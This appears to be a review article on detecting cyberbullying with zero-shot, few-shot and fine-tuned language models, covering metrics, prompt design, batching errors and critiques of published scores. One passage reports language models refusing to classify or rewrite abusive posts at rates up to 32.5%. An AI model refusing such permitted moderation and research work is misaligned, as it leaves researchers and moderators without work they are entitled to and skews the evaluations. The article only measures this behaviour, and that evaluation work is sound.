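# Detecting cyberbullying with zero-shot and few-shot large language models: reported results, evaluation errors and data efficiency

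## Cyberbullying detection, the models compared and how they are scored

Cyberbullying detection automatically sorts online messages into those that bully someone and those that do not. Platforms want it because users post far more than human moderators can read. Early tools matched posts against lists of swear words. During the 2010s researchers turned to statistical classifiers that learn from posts labelled by people, and later to BERT and its relatives, small neural networks that learn much about language before they are trained on labelled posts. Since 2023 many studies have tried general models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, which can classify a post from written instructions alone. If this works well enough, the field no longer needs the large labelled collections it has depended on. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they differ in what they count as bullying,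 which systems they compare and which score they report.

### What counts as bullying

Most later definitions of bullying build on the work of Dan Olweus, who set three criteria: the bully intends harm, the acts recur over time, and the bully has more power than the victim. Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic detection of cyberbullying in social media text*, quote a popular definition of cyberbullying with the same parts: intentional aggression through electronic contact, repeated over time, against someone who cannot easily defend themselves. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberbullying definitions and measurements in children and adolescents*, found seven definitions that survey researchers had given to young respondents. All seven included intent to harm, four included repetition, and only two included an imbalance of power.

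Loosening the criteria online is reasonable because one humiliating post can do lasting damage if many people share it, and power is hard to measure when it may come from anonymity or technical skill. Van Hee and colleagues therefore used a working definition of cyberbullying as content that an individual publishes online and that is aggressive or hurtful towards a victim. Trained linguists then labelled individual posts from the question-and-answer site ASKfm, looking at the surrounding conversation where possible.

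Most detection datasets only label whether a single post is harmful, so they leave out repetition. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, describe this mismatch as common in computational work. Yi and Zubiaga (2022), in *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media*, found that only three of ten accessible datasets both collected whole conversations and followed a rigorous definition. A reported score for "cyberbullying detection" therefore usually measures how well a model spots hurtful posts.

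### A trained classifier and a prompted one

BERT is a text-encoding network that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers and turns each word or word fragment into a list of 768 numbers. Google pre-trained it by hiding words in a large body of text, including Wikipedia, and training it to predict each hidden word from the words on both sides. This gives the network a broad representation of English but does not train it specifically to recognize bullying.

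To make a bullying classifier out of it, a researcher adds one small output layer. Software splits the post into fragments and puts a special marker in front. The 12 layers then process the whole sequence, so that the numbers at each position come to depend on all the other positions. The 768 numbers at the marker's position, written $h$, serve as a summary of the post, and the new layer converts them into a probability for each class:

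$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the weights of the new layer, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are meaningless until the model is trained. During training, the software compares $p$ with the gold label, which is the answer a human annotator gave, and adjusts the weights (normally BERT's as well as the new layer's) to make the right class more probable. This takes a few passes over the labelled posts. RoBERTa, which Facebook built in 2019, works in the same way but was pretrained on more text and longer sequences.

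Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples of the task. The small encoders that researchers usually fine-tune, such as BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and HateBERT, are called BERT-family models.

A generative model such as GPT-4 instead continues a text, one fragment at a time. To classify a post, the researcher writes an instruction, such as a definition of cyberbullying and a request to answer with one of two words, and pastes the post underneath. The model produces one of the words, and a short program converts it into a label. The model's weights stay the same throughout. A model used this way is called a prompted large language model (LLM).

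A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt also contains a few posts with their correct labels, usually one to ten per class. These examples affect the model's answers only while they are in the prompt, because they do not change the model itself.

It is also possible to fine-tune a generative model, and since such models have billions of weights, most researchers do it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

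$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With LoRA, $B$ can have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows, which leaves 65,536 numbers to learn, about 0.4% as many. This reduces computation, but the training still requires labelled posts, so a LLaMA model's score after LoRA training is not evidence of how well it would do with a prompt alone.

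Papers on cyberbullying detection use the term "large language model" loosely. *The Use of a Large Language Model for Cyberbullying Detection* (Ogunleye and Dharmaraj, 2023) tests BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa, all fine-tuned on labelled posts, and uses no prompts. Anyone who goes by the title will mistake its results for those of prompted models. The survey *Cyberbullying Detection* (Philipo, Sarwatt and colleagues, 2024) groups GPT and BERT together as large language models and concludes that this group performs best, which doesn't show whether GPT or BERT does better. The only safe way to tell whether a study prompted its models is to check its methods section.

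### How to score a classifier

Every score in this field is calculated from the same four counts. In an invented test of 100 posts, annotators labelled 10 as bullying, and a model gave the following answers.

| | Model: "bullying" | Model: "not bullying" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label: bullying | 8 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false negatives, FN) |
| Gold label: not bullying | 8 (false positives, FP) | 82 (true negatives, TN) |

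The model finds most of the bullying and raises eight false alarms. The next table compares its scores with those of a program that labels every post "not bullying".

| Score | Formula | The model | Always "not bullying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/(TP+TN+FP+FN)$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | 0.50 | undefined |
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1, bullying class | $2PR/(P+R)$ | 0.62 | 0 |
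| Macro-F1 | mean of the F1 of each class | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| False-positive rate | $FP/(FP+TN)$ | 0.09 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | 0.56 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the same for the useless program and the model. The program gets 90 posts right because 90 posts are harmless. The model also gets 90 right, because its eight false alarms offset the eight bullying posts it catches.

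Precision is the share of the posts a model flags as bullying that really are bullying, and recall is the share of all the bullying posts that it flags. A model can easily score well on one and badly on the other. Van Hee and colleagues used a list of swear words as a baseline, and it reached a recall of about 80% on their English posts but still came last among the systems they compared, because many teenagers also swear at their friends. F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) into an average that stays low if either is low.

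The F1 computed above is for the bullying class only. With "not bullying" as the class to find, the model's F1 is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, $(0.62+0.94)/2 = 0.78$. With six classes it would be the average of six F1 scores, so rare classes always count as much as common ones. The useless program still gets a macro-F1 of 0.47, so a score of 0.5 on a two-class task is much worse than it looks.

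The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, here 8 of 90. On a platform, a higher rate means that more innocent users get a warning.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. The observed agreement $p_o$ is the accuracy, 0.90. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what two parties would reach if each kept its own proportion of "bullying" answers but gave them out at random. The annotators say "bullying" 10% of the time and the model 16%, so

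$$p_e = 0.10 \times 0.16 + 0.90 \times 0.84 = 0.772$$

and kappa is $(0.90-0.772)/(1-0.772) = 0.56$. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers use kappa at least as often to compare human annotators with each other. On whether a post was bullying at all, the linguists who worked for Van Hee and colleagues reached 0.69 in Dutch and 0.59 in English (the English figure is Fleiss' kappa, a variant for more than two people).

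Accuracy is, if anything, more misleading on real data than in the invented test. Of the 113,698 English posts in that ASKfm collection, 5,375 (4.73%) were bullying, so answering "not bullying" every time would be right for just over 95% of them. Ogunleye and Dharmaraj trained their models on posts from Formspring, another question-and-answer site, where 776 of 12,773 texts are bullying and the same answer would be right about 94% of the time. Their RoBERTa model has an accuracy of 95%, but its F1 for the bullying class is 0.66. The paper prints this figure in a column headed "Macro F1-Score", but the column gives the F1 of each class separately, and the average of the two is about 0.82. The same experiment can therefore be defensibly summarized as 0.66, 0.82 or 0.95, and a comparison between two papers means little unless both report the same measure. Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues (2019)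 complained in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection* that numerous studies reported accuracy but not F1.

### The claim for prompting and the claim against it

Prompting is attractive at least as much for the labour it saves as for its accuracy. To extend their method from English to Dutch, Van Hee and colleagues needed linguists to label a second collection of 78,387 posts. Changing the definition of bullying would have meant revisiting the labels, whereas a moderator using a prompted LLM can rewrite a paragraph of the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) reports that this reduces the time needed from months to hours. In the procedure it describes, policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 labels the same set without seeing their answers, and the experts study the disagreements and reword the rule until they are satisfied.

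In 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a decision with reasoning that the developer can inspect (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI recommends them where harms change quickly or where a developer has too few samples to train a good classifier. Explanations matter especially for bullying, because much of it contains no rude words. Huang and colleagues point out that a generative model can identify the hurtful expression, its target and the evidence for the verdict, whereas a BERT-family classifier returns a probability.

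The strongest claim is that a general model can detect cyberbullying with no labelled training data, adapt to a new rule or language as soon as someone writes the instruction, and give reasons for each decision. OpenAI's own procedure still needs labelled examples, though only to check whether the prompt works. The gpt-oss-safeguard models were themselves fine-tuned, even if their users need not do any fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also warn that the explanations may be hallucinated and that predictions change with the wording of the prompt and the version of the model.

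Others argue that a small model trained on the task is more accurate and costs less to run. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa, which it calls "small LLMs", with ChatGPT and Claude Opus on several kinds of text classification. The fine-tuned models scored higher in every case study, and their scores began to level off after only about 200 labelled examples. If that held for cyberbullying, prompting would save perhaps a day or two of labelling. But the tasks were general, and the generative models of early 2024 are long out of date.

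*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) covers a broader set of 32 datasets in eight languages. Zero-shot prompting did well at classifying sentiment but did worse than other approaches on the remaining tasks. Results also varied widely between languages, which is evidence against assuming that a prompt will work as well in a new language, although the trained classifiers showed such gaps too.

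Perhaps the most telling support for the rival claim comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial incentive to say the opposite. In its 2025 announcement, the company concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over every post on a platform takes too much time and computing. Internally, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content worth a closer look and runs the reasoning model only on that content.

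The two claims conflict less than they seem to, since a prompted language model may well beat a classifier trained on 50 labelled posts and lose to one trained on 50,000. The two sides disagree about how many posts within that range a classifier needs to outperform prompting at detecting cyberbullying, and whether the published scores are sound enough to determine that number.

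## How a language model is prompted to classify a post

The invented post "@mia_k nobody wants you at practice tomorrow lol, just stay home" contains no rude words. To classify it with a prompted LLM, a researcher cleans the text, adds instructions and perhaps some labelled examples, sends it all to the model and runs a program that turns the reply into a label. Choices at each step can change the score by several points, and sometimes by far more.

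### From the raw post to the prompt

Fallatah (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Arabic Dialects*, removed mentions, hashtags and all non-Arabic characters from Saudi tweets before testing four models on them, to stop the models from relying on cues about particular users or topics. This precaution makes sense for a trained classifier, which can learn that certain names go with certain labels, but a zero-shot model has no training set of labelled posts to learn this from. Removing mentions can also remove evidence of bullying. Without "@mia_k", the invented post no longer shows that it is aimed at one person. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Close to Human-Level Agreement*, used GPT-4 to find violent language on an incel forum. They only merged repeated line breaks, and the model handled the raw text very well. The raw post therefore seems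 the better default, and a study that changes it should list what it removed.

Fallatah's template limits the answer to "offensive" or "not", forbids any explanation and puts the tweet between delimiters. These show the model where the post begins and ends, which is useful because posts can also contain commands, such as "just stay home". Prompts for open-weight models also need model-specific markers around the instructions. Pan, García-Díaz and Valencia-García (2024), in *Comparing Fine-Tuning, Zero and Few-Shot Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted these markers to each of their four models and warn that, for one model, a missing line break can significantly affect the output. Bad formatting can therefore lower a model's score, and readers can check for this only if the study publishes its complete prompts, as Muminovic (2025) did in *Moderating Harm* for a test on YouTube comments.

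Without a definition in the prompt, a model applies whatever sense of "cyberbullying" it learned in training, so many prompts include one. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), adding a definition of hate speech made almost no difference to the results of Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. Defining both hate speech and non-hate speech raised F1 by 7% on average, and swapping the order of the two definitions added another 3%. Because the swap doesn't change the prompt's meaning, the 3% gain gives a rough idea of how large a difference between two prompts must be before it is worth explaining.

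Adding more context to a prompt does not always improve accuracy. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of congressional bills into topics, and tried every combination of label descriptions, short clarifying notes and examples. The first addition to a minimal prompt brought most of the gain, while later ones added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Some notes covered conventions that nobody could guess, such as the official codebook's placement of abortion under civil rights, when the models kept choosing health. Bullying datasets have similar conventions, such as whether insults between friends count. One way to give a model these conventions is to include annotation guidelines in the prompt, which researchers in Dublin have tested.

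The other way is to look at labelled posts and reword the prompt until the errors go away, which makes the prompt dependent on labelled data. Matter and colleagues did this with 3,028 posts labelled by two people. They studied where GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, revised the prompt and asked the model how to improve it. They used the same posts to tune and evaluate the prompt, so the agreement they report (a kappa of 0.54 with one annotator and 0.62 with the other) is probably somewhat optimistic. A study should state how many labelled posts its authors consulted while writing the prompt, and should keep those posts out of the test.

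### What labelled examples do

If a prompt shows several posts, each followed by "bullying" or "not bullying", and ends with a new post, one of those two labels is by far the most likely continuation. The examples therefore set the output format even if they teach the model nothing about bullying. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) compared examples with correct labels to examples with random ones. The random labels lowered performance only slightly, which suggests that models of that time mostly used examples to learn the format, the set of possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

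In *AfriHate* (2025), which covers abusive language in 15 African languages, Mistral-7B's average macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 is 13 without examples, 39 with five and 41 with ten. Random guessing among three classes would score well above 13, so without examples the model was probably failing to produce usable labels. Five examples fixed most of this problem, and another five raised the score by only two points.

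Examples also convey the dataset's labelling convention. Many studies use the Kaggle cyberbullying tweets, a public set of about 47,000 tweets that Wang, Fu and Lu assembled in 2020. Four of its six classes name the subject of the attack: age, ethnicity, gender or religion. The other two are "other cyberbullying" and "not cyberbullying". The post to Mia mentions none of the four subjects. A general definition of bullying will not show the model which of the other two labels to use, but a few labelled tweets might.

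The benefit of adding examples to the prompt varies widely. In Fallatah's tests, three examples raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.83 to 0.86 on 1,600 tweets, half of them offensive. On a sample with the original class proportions, about 27% offensive, its macro-F1 was 0.84 with or without examples. Llama2-7B barely improved with 4, 8 or 16 examples in the hate-speech experiment described above.

Results vary partly because of which examples go into the prompt. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on hate speech without explicit slurs. Randomly chosen examples brought minimal improvement, while searching the training set for labelled posts similar to the one being classified worked much better. Pan and colleagues saw no such benefit from retrieval. With five examples per class, their best model detected sexism with a macro-F1 of 70.5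 using retrieved examples and 70.9 using the first five of each class in the training set. But they searched for posts close to a fixed sentence, such as "This speech is sexist", rather than to the post being classified. Retrieval also needs a large labelled collection to search, so a study that calls this "8-shot" has used far more than eight labels and could have trained a classifier on the same collection.

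Order matters almost as much as choice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, drew 10 sets of examples and put each in 10 different orders. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, their two measures are

$$\text{order} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i} \text{std}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \text{selection} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j} \text{std}_i(a_{ij})$$

Averaged over all models and tasks, the typical spread was 0.020 when only the order of the examples changed and 0.023 when only the selection changed. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than selection (0.023 against 0.020). The tasks were news topics, exam questions and mathematics, so the spread for abusive posts could well be different. If it is similar, two careful studies of the same model could easily differ by two or three points through chance alone. Researchers can search for a good order, and trying 16 to 32 orders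 recovered over 98% of the best accuracy on classification tasks. But comparing the orders takes about 250 more labelled items, which removes much of the advantage of a method meant to need only a few.

Earlier work cited in *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that models also tend to choose labels that are frequent among the examples or come last. Most researchers therefore give each class the same number of examples. On a two-class task, equal numbers may imply that half of all posts are bullying, although under 5% were in Van Hee and colleagues' ASKfm collection. I know of no measurement of how many false alarms this causes.

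Studies should report where the prompt's examples came from, their order, whether the authors removed them from the test set, and how much scores varied over several draws of examples. Even the number of examples is often ambiguous. Fallatah's "one-shot" template, for instance, shows two tweets, one for each class.

### Turning the reply into a label

At each step, the model gives every possible next fragment $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software picks one with probability

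$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. The closer it is to zero, the more reliably the software picks the most likely fragment, so researchers who want repeatable labels set it to zero or close to it. But Gunes and colleagues found that identical requests at temperature zero sometimes returned different answers. Some models do not let researchers change the temperature. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano always run at a temperature of 1. A study should therefore report the temperature and any reasoning setting, and repeat at least part of the test.

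A paper should also give the exact model version. Hilbig (2026) warns in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* that commercial providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. With an open-weight model, anyone can keep a copy. Matter and colleagues list "gpt-4-1106-preview", which identifies a particular release, as "GPT-4" alone would not.

A model may reply with the single word the prompt asked for, a paragraph of explanation, a label that is not on the list (such as "harassment") or a refusal. Hilbig tested nine models on 34 political science tasks, one text at a time, and found 95 unusable replies among 147,825 (0.064%). Unusable replies are a negligible problem for current models when the texts are mostly mild.

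Models may refuse to classify abusive posts, because developers train them to avoid harmful content. The nine models in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language, depending on the model and dataset. Most refused more often on the dataset with the most references to social groups. Refusal rates are probably lower for detection, because classifying a post is a milder request than rewriting it, but refusals are still a concern if they are concentrated among the worst posts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service returned some refusals as error codes, even though the requests were correctly formatted, so a script that skips errors would silently drop those posts from the test.

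How a researcher handles unusable replies can change the result. Suppose a test contains 10 bullying posts, and the model flags six, misses one and refuses to answer on three. If the researcher drops the refusals, recall is 6/7, or 0.86. If the researcher counts them as "not bullying", recall is 0.60. Pan and colleagues counted replies without a label as "no hate" or "no sexism". Hilbig computed scores on usable replies only and published the failure rates next to them. Either method is acceptable if the paper gives the number of failures in each class, so that readers can work out the other figure.

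### Many posts in one prompt

Researchers who send posts one at a time pay to repeat the instructions with every post. Many therefore put a batch of posts in one prompt and ask for a list of labels. *Batch Prompting* (2023) found that performance usually fell as batches grew, with a significant drop at six items on four of five datasets. Models have improved since then. Pipal and colleagues tested eight recent models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, and six of them lost less than two points of accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt, while costs fell by over 80%. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more and often returned lists that the program could not read.

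Batching several texts in one prompt can cause a model to fail on a particular task even when average scores barely change. When Hilbig put ten texts in each prompt, the average F1 of the local models changed by at most 0.025, but 72% of Gemma 4 26B's replies on one task were unusable. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, failed on 68% of the items in another task when Hilbig batched them.

Misalignment is worse than an unreadable reply because it is harder to notice. If a model returns a plain list of labels for 25 posts and skips the seventh, the next 18 labels go to the wrong posts. Numbering the posts and asking for the number with each label makes these errors easy to detect, and a program should at least check that it received 25 labels.

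Even perfectly aligned labels depend on the other comments in the batch. In a batch of 25, a model labelling the twelfth comment has already read the other 24 and its own 11 earlier labels. Xie and Alanwar had five open-weight models judge 2,000 social media comments for harm in batches of this size, then shuffled the comments into new batches. Between 13% and 16% of the decisions changed, compared with 4% to 7% after trivial changes such as rewording the instruction. The changes went in both directions, so agreement with human labels hardly moved and a normal accuracy check would have missed the problem. For one model, Gemma-4, the share of comments flagged as harmful also fell from 49% to 31% when it judged them in batches. Larger models were somewhat more consistent, changing 8% to 15% of their harm decisions.

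Taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch still left more than half of the changes. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the instructions so that the provider does not reprocess them each time. This seems right for bullying, because a warning to a real user should not depend on which strangers' posts were in the same batch. Researchers who batch posts should report the batch size, how they matched labels to posts, and a comparison with single-post prompts on a sample.

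### GPT-3.5 at 25%

*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and Traditional ML Models for Cyberbullying Detection* (Saquer and Abusaqer, 2025) reports one of the worst published results for prompting. It compared six systems on the Kaggle tweets, using all six classes. GPT-3.5, prompted zero-shot and in batches, reached an accuracy of 25.41%. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 87 to 88% after 13 hours on an ordinary processor, and a random forest, a much older method that combines many decision trees, reached 85.36% in 83 seconds.

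The six classes are of about equal size, so blind guessing would get about 17%. A model that can write a coherent essay on bullying should beat that by more than eight points, and misaligned batches could explain why it did not. If a share $s$ of the tweets receive their own label, which is right with probability $a$, and the rest receive the label of some other random tweet, the expected accuracy is

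$$sa + \frac{1-s}{6}$$

With $a = 0.70$ and $s = 0.16$, this comes to 0.25. A fairly good classifier would score the same as a very poor one if most of its answers were matched to the wrong posts. Replying "sexism" instead of "gender" would also lower the score if the program accepted only exact matches. The abstract attributes the result to the difficulty of using generative models without fine-tuning, but gives neither the batch size nor the share of unusable replies.

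The set-up probably accounts for much of the deficit. In *Cyberbullying Detection via Aggression-Enhanced Prompting* (Saeid, Sabu and colleagues, 2025), which also used the Kaggle tweets, two small Gemma models reached zero-shot macro-F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.79, though possibly with fewer classes. Rerunning GPT-3.5 on a few hundred tweets, one at a time, would show how much of the gap is due to batching. Until someone does, the 25% is not a usable measure of GPT-3.5, let alone of newer models. Similar doubts apply to the chance-level LLaMA scores in a University of Salerno study by Cirillo and others. Even a score of 0.79 would leave prompting well behind RoBERTa.

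### Three examples per class, and a score of 0.99

Saeid and colleagues at the University of Surrey made one of the few direct comparisons of zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and LoRA training for detecting cyberbullying. They tested three instruction-tuned Google models and included three examples per class in the few-shot prompts. For LoRA, they trained the models on 75% of the tweets, about 35,000, in a single pass. The table shows macro-F1 for cyberbullying, except in the last column.

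| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | LoRA | Joint training | Added aggression label | F1 of the aggression label itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The examples helped every model. Gains of 0.20 and 0.23 are far too large to come from a lucky choice or order of examples. The gain of 0.04 for Gemma-2-9B is less certain, though Li and colleagues measured a spread of only 0.012 to 0.015 for a model of that family and size. On a separate task, grading posts by how aggressive they are, the same number of examples per class added only 0.02 to 0.10, possibly because the Kaggle classes are more idiosyncratic and seeing their labelling convention helps more. The low score of 0.34 for Gemma-3-4B could also reflect replies in the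 wrong format, but the paper does not report the share of unusable replies.

The most striking comparison is in the first row, where prompting with about a dozen labelled tweets does almost as well as training on 35,000. I would not read much into this, because an F1 of 0.84 is weak for a model trained on these tweets, given that the random forest at Missouri State had an accuracy of 85%. A single pass with LoRA may have left the model undertrained. With the same training, Gemma-2-9B gained 0.10 over few-shot prompting. The comparison includes no BERT-family model, so we can't tell from it whether few-shot prompting matches the usual alternative.

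The paper mainly proposes a pipeline of two fine-tuned models. The first, trained with LoRA on aggression data, labels the tweet as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or not aggressive. The program then writes this label into the prompt ("This post was predicted as ...") and passes it with the tweet to the second model, trained with LoRA on cyberbullying data. The "joint training" column reports results for an alternative in which one model learns both tasks together. The 0.99 is therefore a result for fine-tuned models, despite the paper's title, and does not support the claim that prompting can replace labelled data.

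Nor is it easy to believe. The aggression label is computed from the tweet, so it contains no information about the gold label that the tweet lacks. In the notation of information theory, with $Y$ for the gold label, $X$ for the tweet and $A$ for the aggression label,

$$I(Y; X, A) = I(Y; X)$$

The hint could still help a model that misclassifies some tweets, because the first stage learned from other data. But its three values describe only the degree of aggression and indicate little about whether an attack concerns religion or ethnicity. To lift Gemma-2-2B from 0.84 to 0.99, the hint would have to remove over 90% of the shortfall from a perfect score. That would require nearly all the errors to be confusions between bullying and harmless tweets, and the hint to be right about nearly all of them. The hint's own F1 was 0.67 on the aggression datasets, some of which are partly in Hindi. The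 labels may be more useful on English tweets, but hardly by enough to produce that gain.

An easier task might explain part of the score. The paper lists only four categories for the Kaggle tweets, omitting "age" and "other cyberbullying", and dropping a vague class such as "other" would help any classifier. But it would have helped the LoRA models just as much, and they scored 0.84 to 0.93. Other possible explanations are the extra training in the second stage and test tweets that leaked into the training data. The paper reports no repeated runs and no control in which the prompt contains a constant or shuffled aggression label. That control would be easy to run, and if the score stayed at 0.99, the aggression label could not be the cause.

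## What a high zero-shot score means: metrics, class balance and sample size

The 0.99 score came from trained models. In Muminovic's test on YouTube comments, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.863, one of the better published scores for prompting alone. Muminovic also published the counts behind the score, so readers can check which kind of F1 it is and estimate how it would change on a platform with less abuse and how much of it could be due to chance.

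### 5,080 comments and one prompt

The comments come from four videos about gaming, lifestyle, food and music. Muminovic downloaded them between April 2024 and May 2025, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training than older test sets. Muminovic and a second annotator labelled every comment and settled disagreements by discussion. They labelled 1,334 comments (26.3%) as harmful, a category that covered bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults and death-related threats, and 3,746 as not harmful. Nearly all the comments are in English, with a few in Arabic and Indonesian.

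Three models classified each comment separately, at temperature zero. They were instructed to output 1 or 0 depending on whether the comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language", with no definition or examples. "Harmful language" is broader than the annotators' rule, which may have caused some of the false alarms. The last column of the table is recalculated from the counts.

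| Model | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, harmful class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,122 | 212 | 143 | 3,603 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.863 | 0.908 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,167 | 167 | 354 | 3,392 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.095 | 0.818 | 0.873 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 961 | 373 | 83 | 3,663 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.022 | 0.808 | 0.875 |

These are good results for a three-sentence instruction and no training data. Many of the errors involve tone. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile" and flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the annotators considered ordinary criticism. The makers of all three models have since replaced them several times.

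### The wrong average and the wrong rival

The June 2025 revision of the paper has a table that lists GPT-4.1's 0.863 under the heading macro-F1. The counts show that it is the F1 of the harmful class:

$$F1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2 \times 1122}{2 \times 1122 + 143 + 212} = 0.863$$

The same formula gives 0.953 for the harmless class. The correct macro-F1 is the average of the two class scores, 0.908, so the mistake understates GPT-4.1's performance.

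Muminovic reports that macro-averaging left the ranking of the models unchanged, but Claude 3 Opus overtakes Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.002 on macro-F1. Averaging the recall of the two classes does preserve the ranking (0.90, 0.89 and 0.85), so Muminovic may have calculated that average instead. A gap of 0.002 is too small to justify preferring Claude, but which model ranks second depends on the average used.

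The same table lists the 0.863 next to 0.674, a published score for BERT on HateXplain. The 19-point gap doesn't show that prompting beats a trained classifier, because HateXplain is a different collection, of posts from Twitter and Gab, and has three classes: hateful, offensive and normal. BERT's score is an average over all three. An invented example shows how much this averaging matters. A classifier sorts 300 posts, 100 from each class, as follows.

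| Gold label | Classifier: "hateful" | Classifier: "offensive" | Classifier: "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Offensive | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Normal | 5 | 15 | 80 |

Its macro-F1 over the three classes is 0.70. If hateful and offensive are merged into one harmful class, the 40 posts it confused between those two count as correct, and the F1 of the harmful class is 0.87. This change in scoring alone adds 17 points, nearly as much as the gap between BERT and GPT-4.1.

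Muminovic says that the figures are not a head-to-head comparison. He left out BERT-family models because they had already been widely studied and, in his view, would add limited insight. That reason is hard to accept, because without them nobody can tell whether 0.863 is better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa would have scored on the same comments. The comments, labels and model outputs are public, so running the missing test would take little effort.

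### An agreement figure that cannot be right

Muminovic gives the agreement between the two annotators as 91.0%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. These figures do not fit together. If both annotators called 26.3% of the comments harmful, the agreement to expect by chance is

$$p_e = 0.263^2 + 0.737^2 = 0.612$$

and kappa is $(0.910-0.612)/(1-0.612) = 0.77$. A different class balance would not rescue the higher figure. Kappa is highest when about half of the comments are harmful, and even then 91.0% agreement gives only 0.82. For a kappa of 0.83 at the real balance, the annotators would have had to agree on 93.4% of the comments.

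At least one figure must therefore be wrong or come from a different set of comments. The lower kappa would still be respectable. But the two annotators first disagreed on about 457 comments (9% of 5,080), more than the 355 that GPT-4.1 got wrong. Any model that scores much higher on this test would have to predict how these two people resolved their disagreements.

### Precision when bullying is rare

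The 26.3% is a product of how Muminovic chose the videos. For each candidate, Muminovic first collected 1,000 comments, and kept the video only if more than 20% of them were abusive. This is a sensible way to find enough bullying to study, but most comment sections are much milder, and precision depends heavily on the share of harmful posts. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and prevalence $\pi$,

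$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of 10,000 comments were harmful, GPT-4.1 would catch 84 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 378 of the 9,900 harmless ones, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate it had on YouTube. Precision would fall from 0.887 to 0.18, so more than four out of five flagged comments would be harmless. The next table shows the same calculation for all three models, with precision first in each cell and then the F1 of the harmful class.

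| Share harmful | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.3% (as tested) | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.37 |

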